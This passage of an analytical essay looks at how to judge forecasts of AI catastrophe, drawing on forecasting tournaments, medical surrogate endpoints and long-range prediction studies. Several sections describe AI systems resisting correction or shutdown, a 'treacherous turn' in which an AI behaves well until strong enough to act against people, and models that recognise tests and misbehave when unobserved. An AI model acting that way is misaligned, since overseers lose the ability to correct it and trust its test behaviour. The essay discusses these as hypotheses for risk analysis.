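| All AI experts (29 or 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

If skill at predicting people correlates with skill at predicting the world, this is evidence for lower estimates. But the last row includes only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

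The pattern could also come partly from the scoring. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose a skeptic and a worried expert try to predict the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, and the skeptic guesses 0.05% while the expert guesses 3%. Both are wrong by a factor of about eight. If the score uses squared distance in percentage points, the expert's penalty is more than sixty times as large, because a guess that is too low can miss by at most 0.38 points. A score based on ratios would penalize them about equally.

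In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts only at long range. These believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. This fits earlier research, cited in their 2022 paper, showing that forecasters rely more on their theories when feedback is slow, especially forecasters who explain everything with one big idea.

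A belief that the danger will arrive late would produce the same pattern of forecasts. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is more capable than people should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, however soon the feedback comes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed less over longer periods. The gap also narrowed in the survey after the XPT. If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, experts put the probability of extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%. The experts' estimate is six times the superforecasters' for 2100 but little more than twice theirs for 2200. If distant feedback were the main cause of the disagreement, the disagreement should grow as forecasts extend further ahead, or at least not shrink.

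Timing doesn't explain everything, though. People who gave higher estimates for AI in the XPT also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that they see the world as more fragile in general. Their overestimates of other people's worry may simply come from working among people alarmed about AI and assuming that the alarm is widespread, which would be a misjudgment of other people rather than of AI.

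Confirmatory search is plausible, but skeptics can do it too, collecting reassuring arguments for decades without an outcome to correct them. It may help explain why neither side persuaded the other, but it gives no reason to prefer the lower forecast. An experiment could separate its effect from that of timing by asking everyone the same long-range questions and telling a random half that a panel would review their forecasts every year. If that half gave less extreme forecasts than the other, that would show accountability matters, since the expected date of the danger would be the same for both.

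### When everyone makes the same mistake

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement, so it can entrench a shared error. In the XPT, for example, both groups gave AI less than a 10% chance of the gold-level performance it later achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who had said 50% would have been much closer to the truth, but would have scored worse than someone who said 5% if the score had depended on matching either group. On a question about 2100, forecasters would receive the same penalty within days, and the outcome would come too late to correct it.

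Karger and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions. They call measures based on agreement a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict real outcomes. They therefore propose *shadowing*, asking people to predict both the outcome and the other team's forecast on every question that will resolve. Researchers could then see whether people who predict others well are also accurate, and whether the link weakens for questions that resolve further in the future.

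Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-range questions. People who predicted others well also gave lower risk estimates. Both findings are compatible with the near-zero correlation that the Forecasting Research Institute found between accuracy and worry. If skill at predicting others had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy and −0.3 with worry, and nothing else connected accuracy with worry, their correlation would be only −0.09, too small for the XPT to detect. It is also possible that people who predict others well are less worried for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as knowing many superforecasters.

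Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe a variant that puts less pressure on people to agree. Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought about China and proposed judging forecasters by how well they predict what each school will say. In the AI debate, the concerned and skeptical groups could predict each other's P(U|c), and researchers could score the predictions the same day. A concerned forecaster might expect skeptics to put catastrophe at 20% if AI proved able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, when the median skeptic would say only 1%. That forecaster has misunderstood the skeptics and may be arguing against a view they don't hold. A correct prediction would show that the forecaster understood the skeptics' view, but not that 1% was right.

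## When accuracy on intermediate questions carries over to the catastrophe

Doctors and economists often have to judge a slow outcome by a quick one. A cancer trial may measure whether tumors shrink because survival takes years to observe, and a school board may look at test scores when it cares about pupils' adult earnings. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which such a substitute is safe to rely on. The same conditions apply to indicator questions, and few questions about AI meet them.

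### A marker that misled doctors

Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors in the 1980s hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. The trial ended early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. A later trial of a third drug also stopped early, in 1992, with more deaths among the treated patients.

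The count of extra beats misled doctors because the drugs also affected the heart in ways the count didn't measure. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test that excludes such cases. He wrote that a *surrogate endpoint*, the quick measurement that stands in for the slow one, should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint" (quoted in *Informed decision-making*). The central requirement is that once you know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict the final outcome. The count failed this requirement in the heart trial, where patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats but died more often.

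Prentice's criteria are hard to satisfy, partly because no trial can prove that the leftover effect is exactly zero. A guideline on reporting trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls them important in concept but of limited use in practice.

Economists try to estimate long-term effects more accurately by combining several early measurements. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use one set of people to learn how early results predict the long-term outcome, then apply that formula to an experiment with only early results. To test the method, they took a California job-training experiment that had followed people for nine years and set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside. They used data from three other sites to learn how results from the first six quarters predicted later employment.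 Applied to Riverside, the formula gave estimates close to the true nine-year effect, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of estimates from the long-term results.

The method needs Prentice's condition and what Athey and colleagues call *comparability*, which means that the early results predict the final outcome in the same way in both groups of people. Athey and colleagues point out that an analyst who has only the two separate datasets can't test either assumption. They could test both assumptions in California because they also had the long-term results.

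For AI catastrophe, there is no other site from which to learn what the indicators predict. That would require data from a set of worlds in which powerful AI arrived, some of which ended badly. The forecasters' own P(U|c) therefore has to replace the formula used in California.

### Applying the test to two forecasters

We can apply the test to forecasters by replacing the treatment with the choice between two forecasters' views. The conditions that *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists for a medical marker have the following equivalents.

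| In a medical trial | Between two forecasters |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the final outcome | They give different probabilities of catastrophe |
| The treatment changes the marker | They give different probabilities for the indicator |
| The marker predicts the final outcome | The answer changes their forecasts of catastrophe |
| Once you know the marker, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome | Once they know the answer, they agree about the catastrophe |

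Real forecasters will never agree exactly, so in practice the last condition requires their remaining disagreement about U to be small. The best question in the adversarial collaboration is far from meeting this condition, since it would leave about 95% of the median pair's disagreement in place.

A marker can also be valid for one treatment but not for another. Similarly, a question that would settle a dispute between one pair of forecasters may be useless for another pair, so it makes no sense to call a question a good proxy for AI risk without saying whose views it is meant to separate.

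### When both sides expect powerful AI

Suppose Nora and Victor both give a 90% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100. If it does, Nora puts catastrophe at 20% and Victor puts it at 0.1%. Neither sees any risk without it, so their overall forecasts are 18% and 0.09%. (The groups in the adversarial collaboration were much like this, at 88% and 90% for powerful AI.)

If powerful AI arrives, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1. Their forecasts of catastrophe rise to 20% and 0.1%, which still differ by a factor of 200. If they also agree about every step on the way there, even a thousand benchmark results will each give a ratio of 1.

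Even if Nora expects slightly faster progress than Victor and is repeatedly right, a third forecaster, Iris, could copy all her forecasts of what AI will be able to do and still agree with Victor that the risk from powerful AI is 0.1%. Iris would have the same record as Nora, so no number of capability questions can show that Nora's 20% is a better forecast than 0.1%.

Asking more questions helps only if they cover different routes to the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of a school program that raises wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills. Testing only mathematics would miss most of the effect, however many tests the pupils took. Only questions about what happens after AI becomes capable could separate Nora from Victor.

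| Step in Nora's argument | Questions that bear on it |
|---|---|
| AI becomes powerful | Benchmarks, revenue, research done by AI (Nora and Victor agree) |
| It acts against its developers' wishes | Whether systems in ordinary use evade correction when nobody has prompted them to |
| Developers fail to fix this | How long fixes take, and whether the behavior returns in the next model |
| Companies use the system anyway | Whether they delay a profitable product after a failed safety test |
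| It does great harm | Deaths and damage from AI incidents, at several thresholds |
| Nobody can stop or survive it | Only indirect evidence, such as how fast societies recover from smaller disasters |

Suppose powerful AI has arrived, so Nora now puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and Victor puts it at 0.1%. The next question is whether a widely used system will keep resisting correction for a year despite its developers' efforts. Nora gives this a 40% chance and would raise her probability of catastrophe to 45% if it happened. Victor gives it a 2% chance and would raise his to 4%. To be consistent, Nora must lower hers to 3.3% and Victor must lower his to 0.02% if it doesn't happen.

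A yes would favor Nora by 20 to 1, and a no would favor Victor by 1.6 to 1. This question is far better than any capability question, but it doesn't meet Prentice's condition. After a yes, their forecasts would differ by a factor of 11, because Victor thinks even an uncontrolled AI would struggle to kill everyone. After a no, they would differ by a factor of about 160. Testing the last row of the table directly would require the disaster itself, so no set of safe questions can resolve the whole disagreement.

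Good behavior from today's models is better evidence about models of similar ability than about much more powerful ones, because a system too weak to resist correction will accept it even if a stronger version would resist. Researchers can partly check for this by asking the same question about each new generation and seeing whether the answer changes as ability grows.

An indicator can also fail because people optimize for it. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who learns from honest advertisements that people who click tend to buy. If the advertiser then switches to clickbait, it gets more clicks without more purchases. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model to pass a particular safety test without making it safer. Question writers should therefore prefer measurements that developers can't easily train toward, or use several that would be hard to satisfy at once without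 solving the real problem.

### Whether good judgment lasts longer than a few years

Nora's record could still count in her favor if people who forecast capabilities well also tend to judge danger well. That is a claim about forecasters rather than about the questions, and researchers can test parts of it. For it to be true, good judgment would have to carry over to longer periods, a different subject and very small probabilities.

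Forecast accuracy over long periods is hard to study because old forecasts are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast gave no range or probability, so there is no way to judge whether it succeeded.

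The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997 did include probabilities. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, measures how well those forecasters separated countries that openly acquired nuclear weapons from countries that didn't. The measure is the chance that a country in the first group had received a higher probability than a country in the second. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

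| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders and secession: both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists could tell likely nuclear powers from unlikely ones almost as well 25 years ahead as five years ahead. But only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became nuclear powers, and only Pakistan did so within five years of a forecast. The scores therefore depend heavily on how people judged those three.

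The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that what matters is *causal regularity*, or how consistently the same causes produce the same result. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for each of them, but borders change for many unrelated reasons. Treisman also thinks that expertise helps most when regularity is moderate, since anyone can predict a very regular process and even experts can't predict a very irregular one.

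AI capabilities look fairly regular by this standard. Sarma and colleagues note that performance has improved quite predictably as developers have used more computing power. Loss of control has no comparable pattern, because nobody has seen it happen on a large scale. The nuclear results therefore give some reason to trust a good forecaster's view of when AI will reach a certain ability, even a decade or two ahead, but much less reason to trust their view of what will follow.

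### From one subject to another

Even closely related subjects may call for separate judgments. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in war. Their answers were almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of whether nuclear weapons would spread (between −0.07 and 0.15). The answers correlated much more strongly with the belief that deterrence is robust (between −0.55 and −0.77), and people who held that belief thought war less likely. Forecasts of AI benchmarks may likewise be a poor guide to forecasts of AI catastrophe. The near-zero correlation between accuracy and worry in the XPT is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence.

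The question about nuclear war has another lesson for anyone who wants to trust the forecasters with the best record.

| Chance of nuclear use within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in those 25 years, so the specialists have the better score. That score doesn't help with the next 75 years, for which the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts. It also depends on a single outcome. If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score on the ten-year and 25-year questions, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a sudden disaster will always overturn the rankings if the top forecasters had dismissed it more firmly than others did. This is a reason to be cautious about praising AI skeptics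 for their record in years without a disaster.

### Probabilities near one in a thousand

Very small probabilities are a separate difficulty. Telling events that happen 0.1% of the time from events that happen 0.2% of the time takes about 16,000 independent cases, with a 5% chance of error either way. Telling 0.1% from 1% takes more than 600. The XPT had 172 questions, most of them about events far more likely than these.

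Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters practice on simulated worlds, where researchers can create as many rare events as they like. This could teach forecasters to use probabilities like 0.1% and 0.01% consistently, but it wouldn't give them any knowledge of AI.

There is a more practical check. Victor may have an argument that puts the risk at 0.01% if it is sound. If he is 99% sure of the argument and thinks the risk would be 10% if it were wrong, his forecast should be

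0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.11%.

Nearly all of this comes from the chance that his argument is mistaken. If people like Victor are right only 95% of the time when they feel 99% sure, the same calculation gives 0.51%, almost five times as much. A few hundred questions are enough to detect such overconfidence. Out of 200 statements made with 99% confidence, someone who is right 99% of the time should get about two wrong, while someone who is right 95% of the time should get about ten wrong.

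The statements should be about AI and describe events that would surprise the forecaster as much as a catastrophe would. The superforecasters, for example, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and it achieved one. One case proves little, but a list of such cases would be better evidence about a 0.1% forecast than a high average score on easy questions.

### A catastrophe without a warning

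All of this assumes that signs of danger will appear before the danger does. Some people who worry about AI doubt it. The best-known statement is a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. A fire alarm tells people that there may be a fire, but it also makes it socially acceptable to leave, since everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. Yudkowsky argued that nothing will do this for artificial general intelligence. Experts will go on disagreeing about how close it is until it is very close, and even the people building something can misjudge how near they are. (In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew.)

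This is mainly a claim about agreement. Yudkowsky's scenario could include plenty of evidence, with people arguing endlessly over what it means. That would be a reason to write indicator questions now, because forecasters who have put in writing that a certain result would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% will find it harder to dismiss that result later.

In stronger versions of the argument, the evidence itself will be missing or hidden. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and makes years of progress in months or weeks. This could happen inside a company before the new systems have had much effect on the economy, so outsiders would see little. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because it expects to be stopped, and acts against people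 only once it is strong enough to succeed.

To see how these views affect the evidence, suppose an observer trusts three positions equally. The first expects danger to build up gradually, the second expects it to arrive suddenly, and the third expects AI to be safe. The question is whether an AI accident will kill at least 1,000 people by 2030.

| | Gradual danger | Sudden danger | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
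| Chance of such an accident | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Observer's trust, before | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After an accident | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After no accident | 24% | 38% | 38% |

A period without accidents is evidence against gradual danger, but it doesn't help an observer choose between sudden danger and safety. People who expect sudden danger are therefore right that a lack of accidents doesn't refute them, but it doesn't support their view over safety either. An accident would be evidence for gradual danger over sudden danger.

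Even a forecaster who expects no accidents should expect AI to do a quickly rising share of AI research, and progress then to speed up, if that research is going to reinforce itself. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with the view that bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas would leave a decade or more between the full automation of research and AI far beyond human ability. A good question for separating the two views would be whether progress speeds up sharply within two years of that automation.

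They suggest that governments should rethink their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of certain research tasks in October 2026 is close to that number, but it measures success only on the tasks people chose to hand over. Sarma and colleagues also caution that companies keep the best data to themselves, and that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at the same pace. All of this evidence concerns only the speed of progress, so Iris could accept it and stay at 0.1%.

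If the treacherous turn hypothesis is right, systems should become better at recognizing tests and should behave worse when they believe nobody is watching. A well-designed test might catch this in a system that is not yet good at hiding it. Suppose a dangerous system would pass such a test 90% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time. A failure would then multiply the odds that the system is dangerous by 10, while a pass would divide them by only 1.1. Many passes would together be strong evidence of safety if the tests were independent, but a system able to hide its behavior in one test could probably hide it in the next.

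So the no-warning argument weakens the evidence from reassuring answers much more than from alarming ones. It undermines the whole method only in its most extreme form, which holds that every possible observation before the catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the catastrophe is coming. Someone who holds that view could be right, but could not earn other people's trust through forecasts.

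### A warning that people act on

A clear warning may also lead people to act and prevent the catastrophe it pointed to. The forecaster who took the danger seriously then looks like an alarmist.

Iran is a possible example from the study of nuclear forecasts. On average, the specialists gave it a 52% chance of openly acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, compared with 46% from others. Iran had not done so by 2022. The forecast may have been too high, or sanctions and other pressure may have prevented it. Tetlock and colleagues report that another of their commentators, the political scientist Paul Poast, complained that a single probability for Iran is of limited use to a government, which would rather know how the odds would change if it eased sanctions or issued an ultimatum.

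The same approach works for AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of a serious warning and, if one comes, a 70% chance of a strong response.

| What happens | Chance | Catastrophe in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and strong response | 28% | 5% |
| Warning and weak response | 12% | 50% |
| No warning | 60% | 15% |

The overall forecast is 16.4%. A question about the warning alone is of almost no use to this forecaster, because the risk is 18.5% with a warning and 15% without one. It scores 0.24% of the maximum value of information, while a question that also covers the response scores 12%, about fifty times as much. A question about AI accidents may therefore seem uninformative only because it leaves out the response. McCaslin and colleagues included the response in their question about AI killing more than a million people, which the superforecasters rated highest.

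Including the response also makes the scoring fairer. If the warning comes, governments respond strongly and nothing terrible follows, this forecaster has done well, having said in advance that the risk would then be 5%, although the 50% would still go unscored. Someone who gives only the 16.4% can't show afterward that the response made the difference.

A forecast that assumes nobody tries to prevent the disaster is harder to make. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. If people could certainly deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but people would still need to prepare for one. Forecasters can calculate the risk from asteroids without human action. The reader doubted that AI has such a baseline, because companies work to make their products controllable as part of selling them. Forecasters can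 avoid this problem by specifying the response they assume, as in the table. Otherwise, two people who both say 5% may mean different things if one assumes heavy regulation and the other assumes none.

Karger and colleagues expect the most useful people in tournaments on existential risk to be those who revise short-range forecasts quickly, and so help governments make small changes in time. Such forecasters could be wrong about 2100 and still be useful if they noticed, a year or two ahead, that some safeguard was about to fail. Short-range questions test that skill directly. But this approach assumes that the danger builds up slowly enough for small changes to work, and people who expect a sudden catastrophe reject that assumption.

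### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. They argue that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it explains why, and that "a good forecaster said 10%" isn't an explanation. An explanation could rest on past cases, as it does for car insurance, but nothing that has happened resembles extinction by AI. It could also rest on a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no such theory covers AI. That leaves only the forecaster's own judgment, which varies enormously from one person to the next.

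They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might instead underestimate the risk, but leave these aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They say the log score punishes underestimates of rare events so severely that someone who is unsure will report the upper end of the plausible range. But a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average, as they concede in a footnote. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is 2.8%, which is near the top of the range. Expected harm depends on the average, so 2.8% is the right number for a decision and not a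 sign of bias.

A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that. Their point about the burden of proof doesn't answer this, because it is about who should have to justify a policy and gives no evidence about what the policy would do. It does explain why they would leave AI unrestricted when the evidence is poor. Someone who thinks a company should have to show that what it builds is safe could accept everything they say about forecasting and still conclude that AI should be restricted.

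How reliable a forecast has to be also depends on what a government wants to do with it. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and we count only the eight billion people now alive, at $1 million each. The measure is worth $800 billion if the risk is 0.1% and $160 trillion if it is 20%. A testing program that costs $10 billion is worth funding on either forecast, so the government doesn't need to find out which is right. A long worldwide halt that costs $20 trillion is worth it only on the higher forecast, so the government has to decide which forecaster to trust.

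This calculation assumes that the measure works, which may be as uncertain as the risk itself. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make things worse, no probability of catastrophe could justify them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favor policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and the calculation helps identify those.

Indicator questions partly meet the demand for an explanation. A conditional tree shows the public which events worry a forecaster and how much each one matters, and people can object to any step. A government would still have to argue for the last step, from the final indicator to the catastrophe, because no forecaster's track record covers it.

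### Strength of evidence in place of one number

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into exact numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking for more numbers rather than giving them up.

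Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this 1/6 the *Belief*. Two are known to be blank, so at most four of the six could have one, and this 4/6 is the *Plausibility*. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of the die that you haven't seen.

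An expert on AI risk would similarly divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The ordinary probability is the share for catastrophe divided by the sum of the shares for and against. Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration's starting forecasts of 25% and 0.1%, and shows that both groups could have the same Belief.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
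|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Skeptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

Nobody asked the groups for these figures, and Lohn thinks their actual Beliefs probably differed. If the table were accurate, though, the dispute would be entirely about how strong the evidence for safety is, which a single probability from each side would not show. The most useful indicator questions would then test the skeptics' reasons for confidence, such as the claim that developers will notice and fix bad behavior in time.

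Lohn admits that the new numbers are as hard to check as the old ones, and that they might be less accurate because people have had less practice with them. Combining experts' numbers is also awkward. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%.

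For judging forecasters, the main weakness is that ignorance doesn't affect the score. Someone with 25% of evidence for, 75% against and no ignorance has the same probability as the concerned group in the table, and would get the same log score on any outcome. A forecaster could therefore claim to be very ignorant without changing their score. Indicator questions can roughly check such claims. A person who is 99.8% ignorant has very little evidence to outweigh, so good new evidence should change their forecast a lot. If several relevant questions resolve and the forecast doesn't move, either the answers were uninformative to the forecaster or the forecaster overstated their ignorance.
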